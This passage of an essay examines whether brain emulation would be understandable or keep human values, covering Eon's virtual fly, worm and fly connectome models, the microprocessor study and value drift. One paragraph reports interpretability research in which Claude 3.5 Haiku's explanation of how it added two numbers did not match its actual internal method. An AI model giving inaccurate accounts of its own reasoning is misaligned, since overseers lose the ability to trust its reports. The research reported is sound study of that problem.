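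Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post that followed the video, is more cautious. The engineers connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan. The combined system repeats four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
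2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. The software reads the activity of a few chosen neurons, most of which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns it into instructions such as "go forward".
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

Most of what viewers saw happened in the last step. The fly found its food by following invisible taste cues, and the banana slices in the video were decoration.

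| Behaviour | What the brain model did | What the other software did |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Neurons called oDN1 set the forward speed | Controllers trained to imitate real flies moved the six legs |
| Turning | Neurons called DNa01 and DNa02 set the direction | The walking controllers carried out the turn |
| Grooming | Virtual dust activated touch neurons, and activity spread to neurons that command grooming | A controller moved the forelegs over the antennae |
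| Feeding | Activity spread from sugar-sensing neurons to MN9 | The body model performed the feeding movement |
| Seeing | Visual signals entered the brain model but barely affected behaviour | A separate published model of the fly's visual system produced those signals |

So the wiring helped determine what the simulated fly did, but separately built controllers determined how it moved. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, and Eon's model had none of them. Eon's engineers also set by hand how strongly a command neuron's activity affected, for example, the speed of a turn. They compare their method to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. This is sensible for a demonstration, but it leaves out much of what an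 emulation is supposed to reproduce.

One objection came about two weeks after Eon's announcement, when Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues joined a virtual fly body to a model of a worm's brain. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for better results, to train a network that translated the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the virtual fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who was not involved, as saying that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon had not published enough detail for him to tell whether its model was more accurate than a random one.

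Brunton's system shows that a lifelike walk is very poor evidence of a lifelike brain, although it differed from Eon's system, in which Eon set the links between brain and body by hand. A fairer test of Eon's fly would be to scramble its wiring and see which behaviours disappear. Feeding would probably disappear, because the signal from sugar has to reach MN9. Walking might survive as long as something activated the right command neuron.

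Other neuroscientists objected mainly to the word "uploaded". In Techyes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), a copy of an article from The Verge, Alexander Bates of Harvard Medical School says the claim isn't credible and adds, "Also, the fly does not fly." Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University says Eon was "not even close" to capturing the full brain. Andregg stood by his claim but said there are different levels of uploading. Shiu told The Transmitter that the system is not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

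Andregg's idea of levels is reasonable, but it makes the announcement less impressive. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that if Eon's fly is a partial upload, then so was Shiu's 2024 model, and so is any brain model that uses anatomical wiring.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) explains how the body can hide faults in the brain. If the body can already balance and walk on its own, it can turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a neat step. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, would instead compare activity inside the model with activity inside real flies. For example, flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, and activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. A faithful emulation should have the same moving activity, even if losing it would make no visible difference to how the emulation walks.

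The same problem would arise with an emulated person. If other software corrected her speech or blocked some of her actions, she might seem kind because of that software, and observers would learn little about her motives from her behaviour.

### Fly brains in video games

After the male fly's map appeared in September 2026, programmers connected it to several video games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes a project by the software engineer Alex Wormuth that uses the shooting game *Doom*. Each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and the program translates the resulting activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, in the hope that the simulated fly will learn to survive. In another project, which connected the map to a Super Mario game, Mario repeatedly took off and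 bumped into a wall.

These projects were easy to build because the hard part was already done. Pinheiro (2026), in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft*, says that one programmer fit the wiring into a file of about 23 megabytes and put it in a mod for the game *Minecraft*. To do this, the programmer left out connections with fewer than five synapses and used the same simple neuron model as Shiu's team.

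Mineault looked at the code of the projects that had published theirs and found that most do not show a fly's brain turning what it senses into action. One programmer, who had built a demonstration with the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, said that it had overtrained on one song and could not play others, so it was hardly using its visual input. Some programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and others changed the connectome's own connections to suit the game. A program trained in either way may play well, but its success is little evidence of how a fly's brain works.

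Mineault is more hopeful about the map itself. Because it includes the nerve cord, researchers can begin to replace the ready-made controllers that moved Eon's fly with the neurons that control movement in a real fly. But he says getting the full loop from sensation to movement to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem.

### The mouse and the human

Wissner-Gross thinks that, after the fly, emulating a mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind". The mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as the fly. But Eon's engineers started their work on the fly with a finished map of its brain, a tested model and a ready-made body, and nobody has a complete map of a mouse's brain.

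The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely reconstructed is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons, and software has identified 523 million synapses in it, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current projects aim to reconstruct ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain.

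Models of the mouse brain are also partial. Asimov Press describes a model of a column in the visual cortex with 50,000 neurons, while a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute describes a model of the same kind with 230,000. Even the larger model has only about 0.3% as many neurons as a mouse.

Researchers have imaged about one cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. They identified about 16,000 cells in it and had fully proofread 104 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their survey.

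In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. According to Asimov Press, they used a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors, and the model ran at 1/120 of the brain's speed, so simulating about five minutes took about ten hours.

The team inferred the wiring of 86 billion neurons from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Such a scan is far too coarse to show individual cells, let alone synapses. They also gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number. The simulation was an impressive feat of computing, but it could not have reproduced the author's mind, because the scan did not contain the details that make his brain different from other people's.

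We can learn little about a brain from its number of neurons. An elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a person, but we wouldn't expect it to be three times as intelligent. Any two people have roughly the same number, but they remember different things and care about different people. To emulate one of them, a model would need the right connections, with the right strengths, between neurons that respond in the right way. By this standard, Shiu's model of a fly brain is much closer to being an emulation than Fudan's model of a human brain, even though Fudan's has over 600,000 times as many neurons.

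### How the models measure up

Zanichelli and colleagues describe brain models on seven scales that run from pure simulation to full emulation. They use these scales to define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must include to count as an emulation at all. Shiu's fly model does well on some of the scales and badly on others:

| Scale | Pure simulation | Full emulation | Fly model of 2024 |
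|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Artificial or random | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Measured connectome |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | The brain, without the nerve cord |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including cells other than neurons | Excitatory or inhibitory, otherwise identical |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including growth and loss of connections | None |
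| Detail of each neuron | Simple artificial units | Several compartments | A single point that spikes |
| Neuromodulation | None | Interacting systems with feedback | None |
| Timing | No concept of time | Microseconds or faster | The time scale of spikes |

Eon's fly uses the same brain model, so adding a body doesn't move it up most of these scales. Eon's engineers acknowledge that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, all of which change how a real fly responds. Fudan's model has the right number of neurons, but its wiring is mostly inferred.

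Zanichelli and colleagues rated models of all five species in their survey, and none scored highly on everything. The Asimov Press essay lists what its author thinks any viable emulation must have: a wiring diagram, some types of cell other than neurons, systems that modulate the brain, such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with activity. It concludes that no existing model has them all. Even a model with all of these features might not be a faithful emulation.

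Researchers disagree about how much of this detail matters. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader argues that brains evolved to work in noisy conditions and that neurons become more interchangeable as networks grow, so a crude model of a large brain might work surprisingly well. Another replies that brains may tolerate small random errors but not the same error everywhere. A tiny dose of LSD changes a person's behaviour dramatically, and a model that omitted an important chemical signal might seem fine until that signal mattered.

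Zanichelli and colleagues propose that researchers collect neural recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies. Researchers would then use these data to find out which details a faithful model needs and how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. For a mouse or a person, modellers would have to rely on such predictions, because nobody expects to record all of the neurons.

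## Does copying a brain's structure explain how it works?

Copying a brain's structure does not by itself explain how the brain works. A perfect copy would behave like the original even if nobody knew what its parts compute. This is the main objection to the claim that copying a brain would let us understand it. Sandberg and Bostrom accept the objection in their roadmap, since they expect engineers to be able to copy a brain without a theory of the mind. A defender of the claim can still argue that a running copy would make an explanation much easier to find, but the evidence for that is mixed.

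The definition of emulation gives a precise way to put the objection. To emulate a brain, engineers need the rule f that takes its state x from one moment to the next. For a human brain, x would be a list of many billions of numbers, and f would be an enormous collection of small rules about neurons and synapses. To understand the brain, people would also need a summary h, which reduces the state to a few quantities that matter, and a short rule r for how those quantities change:

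y(t) = h(x(t)),  y(t+1) ≈ r(I, y(t))

An electrician who copies Marr's cash register wire by wire gets a working register, because the voltages in her copy change as they do in the original. But copying doesn't tell her how the voltages represent the running total, or that the register adds the price of each item to it. Some systems, perhaps including parts of the brain, may have no short rule that comes close to describing what they do.

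So the understanding claim also requires that people who have f and can run it will be able to find h and r.

### A perfect copy of a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this premise on a machine that people already understand, the MOS 6502 chip. It ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. A separate team of engineers had removed its casing with acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring using software and human checking, much as neuroscientists trace a connectome. Their map of 3,510 transistors was accurate enough for a simulated chip to run real games.

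Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They could record every transistor at every moment, which nobody can do with the neurons of a living brain. Then they applied the standard methods of neuroscience to see whether they could learn what engineering students already know about the chip.

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can no longer do without it. So Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. But 186 transistors were necessary for only one game. The transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, which one game needs and another doesn't. None specialises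 in a particular game, so a researcher who inferred from these results that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong would be wrong.

Neuroscientists also look for neurons whose activity varies with something the animal sees. A few of the chip's transistors seemed similar, because how often they switched on depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel. Jonas and Kording give five examples, but they knew from the chip's design that none of these transistors is directly involved in setting the brightness.

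Other methods did slightly better. A statistical technique for inferring which region influences which got some of the chip's traffic right, but in *Pitfall* it missed how the accumulator, which holds the results of the chip's arithmetic, influences the other registers. Jonas and Kording also used software to reduce the activity of all the transistors to six combined signals, which amounts to an automated search for h. Some of the six closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording could recognise these only by comparing them with a list of 25 known signals, and knowing that a chip has a clock doesn't explain how it computes.

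A good description of this chip is that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes a number in a register or in memory. None of the methods led to this description.

Jonas and Kording's study is strong evidence that researchers using only the usual methods can't work out how a system works, even with a perfect copy and full access to it. It is weaker evidence that nobody could do better. Jonas and Kording blame the methods, and think researchers would have learned more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was executing, or had known that chips contain adders and searched for one. They also recorded only the start of each game, because their simulator was too slow for the games to be played.

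The 6502 chip should be much easier to understand than a human brain, because it is deterministic and has one type of transistor, whereas the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. Jonas and Kording allow that brain areas may be more specialised than parts of a chip, which would make the brain easier to study, but they suspect this specialisation is partly an illusion. The biggest difference may be that a small team designed the 6502 and could explain it to others, whereas the brain has no designers who could explain what a circuit is for.

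### Forty years with a worm's wiring

A copy of a real nervous system may also be incomplete. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and neuroscientists published its wiring in 1986 after about fifteen years of work, but nobody has yet made a faithful emulation of the worm.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has built a virtual worm that can crawl. But in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm can't respond to what it touches. It also can't yet find food by smell, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn, all of which real worms do.

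In BAAIWorm (2024), a Chinese model, a simulated worm's nervous system moves its body, and what the body senses feeds back into the nervous system. The model represents 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, each with many compartments and up to 14 types of ion channel (the pores that let electric current into and out of a cell), and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags realistically towards food. When the modellers removed its synapses or the branches of its neurons, the network's activity broke down and the worm had trouble moving forward.

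This model is an impressive piece of engineering, but it covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons and one kind of behaviour. Its makers checked their neuron models against electrical recordings from only five neurons. They didn't measure the strengths of the synapses, but used software to adjust them until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The resemblance is therefore partly a result of the fitting, and gives limited evidence that the model works as a worm does.

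*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of how much we can learn from the worm's wiring. The researchers engineered worms whose neurons they could both activate with light and watch through a microscope. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron in a worm's head and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical standard, 1,310 of these pairs were functionally connected, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

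Randi and colleagues then compared the results with a simulation built from the connectome. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to affect each other, and the pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response tended to have larger ones. But the simulation predicted the size of the responses across all pairs poorly. Its R², the usual measure of fit, was below 0, which means that guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate. The fit was still poor when Randi and colleagues let software choose the best strength and sign for every connection in the diagram.

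One reason is that worm neurons can also communicate without being directly connected. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to other neurons. Neuroscientists had mostly thought that neuropeptides slowly changed a neuron's general state, but Randi and colleagues found that they can trigger a response in less than a second. A neuron called RID has only a few, weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that activating it would have no effect on three particular types of neuron. In living worms, all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, and think there are probably more.

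This finding has several limitations. The worms could not move during the experiment, and the genetic engineering had made them sluggish. The simulation relied on assumptions about timing and other details, which may explain some of the disagreement. Drifting chemicals may also matter more in a tiny animal because they have less far to travel.

Neuroscientists have used the worm's wiring diagram to work out parts of the circuits for several reflexes, including the one for crawling backwards, so the worm doesn't prove, as sceptics sometimes suggest, that a wiring diagram explains nothing. A map that also included neuropeptides and their receptors would have hinted at RID's hidden influence, because all three types of neuron carry receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

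The lesson from the worm is therefore mainly about what a copy has to include. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no existing simulation of the worm accounts for neuropeptides. If modellers added them and got a faithful emulation, they would have f for a worm. But like Jonas and Kording, they could still have a perfect copy without a good summary of it.

Neuroscientists can also predict a worm's brain activity without explaining it. Simeon and colleagues (2024), whose work Zanichelli and colleagues describe, trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. Given a stretch of activity, the best networks could predict the next 20 seconds or so. The predictions improved with more data, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recordings from about 8,400 worms would extend them to around two minutes. But someone who wanted to know why a worm turned left would still have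 to explain how the worm's own network works, and would also have to explain the artificial one.

### Many ways to produce the same behaviour

Even if modellers could measure everything in one animal, they would still need to know which measurements matter, and work by the neuroscientist Eve Marder suggests that this is difficult. She studies a group of about 30 neurons that drives the rhythmic movements of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. In 2004, she and her colleagues Astrid Prinz and Dirk Bucher simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell circuit from this group, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and neuron properties. Hundreds of thousands of versions produced a rhythm within the range they had measured in real animals, and some of these had very different settings from each other.

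Different combinations of neurons and synapses can produce the same behaviour, which makes it hard to infer a mechanism from behaviour. It also complicates the usual practice of filling gaps in a model with measurements from other animals. One lobster may get its rhythm from a strong synapse and a sluggish neuron, and another from a weak synapse and an excitable neuron. A model that averages the two might not produce a proper rhythm.

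The differences can stay hidden until conditions change. Marder's group found that crabs with similar stomach rhythms at ordinary temperatures lose those rhythms in different ways when the water becomes very warm. Two emulations of one person that both fit the available data well could likewise pass the same tests, then behave differently under an untested kind of stress.

The same wiring can also produce different behaviour, because the brain's chemical signals strengthen some connections and weaken others. Randi and colleagues therefore describe the wiring as a menu of possible circuits from which these signals select. A wiring diagram doesn't show which of these circuits are in use at a given moment.

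Experts can study the same complete wiring diagram and reach opposite conclusions. Some analyses of the fly's connectome found that a short path links almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals spread easily through the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* argues, from a mathematical model of how activity would flow along the same kind of wiring, that the brain works as many small, largely independent circuits, and that stimulating one has little effect on the rest. To answer a question as basic as whether the brain works as one network or many, researchers will have to stimulate neurons in living flies and see how far the signals go.

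### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

The most expensive attempt to understand the brain by simulating it took place in Europe. In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, on an IBM supercomputer. He planned to model a small piece of rat cortex neuron by neuron and work up to larger brains. In a 2009 talk he said a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission selected his much larger Human Brain Project as a flagship research programme, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over a decade. Markram argued that a simulation would bring together neuroscience's scattered findings and help doctors understand brain diseases.

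Many neuroscientists thought this was the wrong way round. In July 2014, more than 150 of them signed an open letter that criticised the project's narrow aims and its management and threatened a boycott. Hundreds more signed later. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, called the goal of a large-scale simulation "radically premature". Critics argued that nobody knew enough about the brain to decide which details the model should include, or to tell whether the model was right.

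In 2015 the Blue Brain team published a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team studied samples of neurons, worked out rules for how different types tend to connect, and had software generate the circuit from those rules instead of tracing the wiring in a rat. The model reproduced a number of findings from experiments on living tissue.

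The Human Brain Project changed its leadership after a mediation committee backed many of the critics' complaints, and it shifted its focus to building shared tools. It ended in 2023 after spending about 600 million euros. It produced detailed brain atlases, software and an online research platform called EBRAINS, but no working simulation of a human brain.

This history is good evidence against confident timetables. It is less useful for judging whether copying a brain would explain how it works, because neither project produced a faithful copy of any brain. The critics did identify a circularity in Markram's plan, though. He wanted a simulation to find out how the brain works, but he needed to know a good deal about how it works to choose what to simulate. Scanning one brain in enough detail could avoid some of this problem by supplying the wiring, although researchers would still have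 to decide what else to measure.

### Could a wiring diagram leave out the mind?

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues that a copy of the brain's wiring may omit much of what matters about a mind. Anyone who expects a copy of the connections to preserve thoughts, feelings and character is assuming functionalism, the view that a mental state depends only on its role in the whole system. For a functionalist, a belief is whatever is caused by perception, supports inferences and combines with desires to produce action, and a silicon chip could in principle play the same role as a neuron.

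Mandelbaum finds this plausible for beliefs but much less so for feelings. Two of the three main theories of consciousness he discusses are functionalist. In one, a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it, and in the other, when it is available to many other mental processes, such as speech and reasoning. The third, associated with the philosopher Ned Block, is a biological theory in which consciousness depends on the particular electrical and chemical machinery of brains.

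One argument for the biological theory uses an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a signal just after the letters vanish tells them which row to report, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without the signal, they can report only three or four of the twelve. Block concludes that they consciously see all twelve letters but can use only a few, so being conscious can't be the same as being available to the rest of the mind. Other philosophers dispute this, and Mandelbaum doesn't claim that the biological theory is true.

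Mandelbaum's stronger evidence is that a connectome doesn't record serotonin, dopamine or hormones such as testosterone, which influence mood, motivation and aggression. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy, or cause hallucinations, in minutes and probably without changing any connections. In the worm, chemicals of this kind act on every neuron and synapse. He thinks it would be very strange if they changed what every neuron does without affecting the mind.

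He concludes that anyone who accepts this evidence has two options. They can adopt the biological theory, in which case an emulation on a computer might have no experiences. Or they can remain functionalists but hold that the important functions happen below the level of neurons, perhaps far below. Emulation would then still be possible, but engineers would have to copy so much more detail that it would no longer be an easy way to create a mind.

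Mandelbaum also argues that if wanting something involves feeling a certain way, an upload without feelings might want nothing. Many philosophers think that beliefs exist only alongside desires, so the upload might not believe anything either. People who planned to reason with uploads as they do with other people would instead have "giant calculators that we neither knew how to control nor understood the mechanics of".

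This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a connectome to be enough, but neither Sandberg and Bostrom nor Zanichelli and colleagues expect that. Mandelbaum's evidence shows that an emulation would have to model such chemicals, but not in how much detail. The difference between tracking the level of serotonin near a synapse and tracking every molecule of it would be enormous.

His argument about motivation also seems to depend on more than the biological theory. If an emulation reproduces every cause that leads from a thirsty person's brain to her hand reaching for a glass, it will reach for the glass too. If the biological theory is true, the emulation may feel no thirst, which would matter a great deal morally, but people could still predict its behaviour about as well as hers. An upload would lack motivation in the practical sense only if its makers had left out some of the causes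 of action.

However, he identifies an assumption that many safety discussions leave unstated. People trust each other without understanding each other's neurons, and supporters of emulation often expect to trust uploads in the same way. If the copy were too crude to be trusted this way, nobody would have an explanation of how it works to rely on instead.

### Opening up a running copy

One could reply that an emulation would be far better to study than a brain. Researchers could pause it, record every neuron, change one synapse and run it again from exactly the same starting point. *OpenWorm*, an overview of the worm project, makes this case for simulations in general. Because modellers control every detail, they can easily delete a set of synapses or neurons, whereas an experimenter might need to breed a new strain of animal.

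Models of the worm already show how this can help. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation of the core neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. The modellers stimulated its neurons one at a time, as Randi and colleagues had done in living worms, and compared the results. Without stimulation, the forward neurons settled at higher levels of activity than the reversal neurons, so the circuit is biased towards going forwards. That bias is a small piece of understanding, and it is the kind of short summary that h and r stand for.

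The microprocessor study is the main reason for caution about this reply. Jonas and Kording could pause, record and damage their chip freely, and their methods still failed to explain how it worked. Access removes the practical obstacles to an experiment, but researchers still have to work out which experiment to do.

A large brain has too many combinations of neurons to test them all, so researchers would need good ideas about where to look. Activating each neuron once, on its own, would take 302 runs of an emulated worm and 86 billion runs of an emulated person. Some effects appear only when neurons are activated together, and testing every pair would take about 45,000 runs for the worm and nearly four thousand billion billion for the person.

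Such ideas can be very productive, as Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) showed in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. To test whether wiring could reveal what individual neurons do, they modeled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections from the connectome. The connectome leaves out some properties of neurons, such as how quickly they respond. The model used the same values for all neurons of a type, so only 734 numbers were unknown, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

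The team found these numbers by training the model to work out which way things were moving in video clips, with the same methods that AI companies use for neural networks. They chose this task based on what they knew about the circuit's purpose, and used no recordings from flies in training. They then compared the model's neurons with those of real flies, using measurements from 26 earlier studies.

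Some neurons in a fly's eye respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The typical prediction from the team's best models was correct for all 32 types of neuron where experimenters knew the answer. The models also correctly identified two families of neurons, T4 and T5, as detecting the direction of movement. The results suggest that several other types might do this too, which experimenters can now test.

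This is the best reply to the objection so far, because the team reproduced what the fly does and also learned what particular neurons contribute. But they needed both the real wiring and training on a task. When they gave the model the real wiring but random values for the missing numbers, it could still distinguish neurons that respond to brightening from those that respond to dimming, but it predicted poorly which neurons detect the direction of movement. When they trained it on the task but gave it only a rough account of which types of neuron connect to which, it predicted neural activity badly.

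In Marr's terms, the researchers supplied the top level, the task, and took much of the bottom level from the connectome. That worked because neuroscientists have known for decades that this part of the fly's brain detects motion. Nobody can state the task nearly as well for most of the human cortex. It is hard even to imagine what data could train a model of the circuits that make someone loyal to her friends.

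Knowing the wiring and the task was not enough to determine a single set of settings for the model. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models with the same connectome, and these performed the task about equally well with a variety of settings, rather like Marder's simulated stomach circuits. The team relied mainly on the models that did the task best, and used agreement between them to judge how far to trust a prediction.

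Researchers can sometimes guess what a circuit does from its wiring. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) examines the connections of six types of neuron in the fly's visual system and predicts that they help the fly see shapes by responding to the orientation of lines and edges. This was possible partly because neuroscientists had spent decades studying similar neurons in other animals and knew what such a circuit might look like. The predictions still need to be tested in living flies.

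### The comparison with trained networks

The understanding claim is comparative, so how well people understand de novo AI matters as much as how well they understand the brain.

Engineers who design a chip like the 6502 know what each circuit is for, so the claim would clearly be false if de novo AI were built the same way. But with today's language models, engineers write the training program, and the training sets billions of numerical weights that no one chose. Anyone who has the file can read every weight, record the activity of every unit and rerun the network from any point. People therefore already have the complete access to trained networks that they would have to an emulation, and work on these networks shows how much that access helps in practice.

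In 2017 Jonas and Kording wrote that researchers had made progress with networks that classify images but that more complex ones were still "completely opaque". Since then, a field called interpretability has grown up around the problem, and it has had successes. In 2025, for example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the size of the answer, and another calculates that the last digit is 5. The network combines the two to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one.

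Both methods give the same total, so no one could have discovered which one the model used from its answers alone. The finding also shows that a system's own account of its reasoning may be wrong. This is also true of people, and presumably would be of emulated people.

But the same researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they were explaining a simplified model of the network that did not capture everything the original did. Interpretability is advancing quickly, so newer tools may well do better. Still, years of work with full access had produced a partial understanding of systems that are in many ways simpler than a brain. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and it has a few standard kinds of unit. An emulated brain would have hundreds of types of neuron and several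 systems of chemical signals, and its synapses would change as it learned.

Emulations might be easier to understand than language models in some ways. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for more than a century and know roughly what many of its regions do, whereas interpretability researchers began with no such map of a language model. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that their method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to only a small share of the others, as is the case in the brains of every species examined so far. In most language models, each unit in a layer takes input from many others, which leaves open far more possibilities for how the network works.

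These advantages could prove important, but for now they are reasons for hope more than evidence. The only working brain models that researchers can explain in any depth are of small circuits in worms and flies, and in each case researchers already had a good idea of what the circuit was for. If someone ran a faithful emulation of a human brain today, they would probably study it with tools much like those that interpretability researchers use on language models, and the emulation would be harder to understand than a language model.

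## Would an emulated person keep human values?

A faithful emulation would start with the values of the person it copied, because whatever makes that person kind or loyal must be somewhere in the brain. The emulation is much less certain to keep those values, because it would have to learn through an imperfect copy of the brain's chemistry and live in conditions that no human has experienced. Human values are also not especially safe.

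The values claim draws on how people trust each other in ordinary life. As an argument, it goes:

1. People trust some other people without understanding their neurons, because they know how those people tend to behave.
2. A faithful emulation of a person would tend to behave in the same ways.
3. So people have as much reason to trust the emulation as they had to trust the person.

Patients trust surgeons, and parents trust babysitters, because of their good records. People could trust an emulation for the same reason if the original person had behaved well. This argument has the advantage that nobody needs to explain how the brain works. But a babysitter's good record doesn't show that she could safely run an army. The original person's record justifies trusting the emulation only if the emulation stays faithful to that person as it learns, and if the tendencies that people relied on carry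 over to its new life.

### Could a copied brain learn in the right way?

To model a brain that learns, researchers need a fast rule for how neurons respond to each other and a slow rule for how synapses change as a result:

v(t+1) = F(I, v(t), w(t))

w(t+1) = w(t) + P(v(t), w(t), c(t))

Here v is neural activity, w is the synaptic strengths, I is sensory input, and c is the levels of chemicals such as dopamine. F is the fast rule, and P is the slow rule, which governs plasticity.

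In the fly model that Shiu's team built in 2024, P is zero, so every synapse keeps the strength it started with. A human emulation with fixed synapses might manage a short conversation, because ongoing activity can carry information for seconds or perhaps minutes. But nothing that happened to it would leave a lasting trace. After a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953, Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, though he could still learn new skills with his hands. The emulation couldn't learn those skills either.

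If a person's values are stored in her synapses, keeping the synapses fixed in her emulation would make it safer by preventing her values from drifting. But she also couldn't remember a promise she made an hour ago, so she would be useful only for short jobs. For longer jobs, P has to be roughly right.

Getting P right is probably much harder than getting F right. Neurons respond within milliseconds, and biologists have understood the electrical part of that response for decades. Lasting changes in a synapse take minutes to hours, and new connections take days to weeks. Both depend on cells switching genes on and making proteins. To learn how a synapse changed, researchers have to measure it at least twice. Microscopes can follow some synapses near the surface of a living mouse's brain for weeks, but the most detailed methods work only on dead tissue.

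Small mistakes in P can add up. Suppose a copied synapse changes a million times, and each change is wrong by 0.01% of the synapse's original strength. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total error is typically about 10% of the original strength. If they all go in the same direction, the total error is a hundred times the original strength. Real brains have processes that pull overactive neurons back towards normal, which would limit the damage, but modellers would have to copy those correctly too.

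Drugs give some idea of what such mistakes in the brain's chemistry might do to a person. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories. *Personality Change During Depression Treatment* (Tang et al., 2009) compared patients on the antidepressant paroxetine with patients on a placebo whose depression had improved as much. Those on paroxetine became less prone to negative emotions and more outgoing. Drugs for Parkinson's disease that imitate dopamine can change what people want. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub et al., 2010) surveyed 3,090 patients and found problems such as compulsive gambling, shopping or sexual behaviour in 17% of those taking these drugs and 7% of those who were not.

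The evidence from sleep and genes is weaker than people often suggest. In *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, Newbury and colleagues (2021) pooled experiments and found that losing sleep harmed memory moderately if it happened before learning and slightly if it happened afterwards. One variant of the gene for COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, changes a single amino acid and makes the enzyme less active. Early studies linked this variant to differences in how people think, but Barnett, Scoriels and Munafò (2008) combined the later studies and found little if any association with cognitive ability. Brains apparently compensate well for some chemical differences.

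So an emulation with slightly wrong chemistry would probably still talk coherently. It might resemble its original after years on an untested drug, with a different mood, personality and way of learning. That wouldn't necessarily make it dangerous, since most people who take antidepressants are as honest as they were before. The Parkinson's drugs are a more worrying precedent, because dopamine helps the brain learn what is worth pursuing. An emulation with an error in its dopamine system could be articulate and well informed, yet gradually come to want different things.

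### How could anyone tell?

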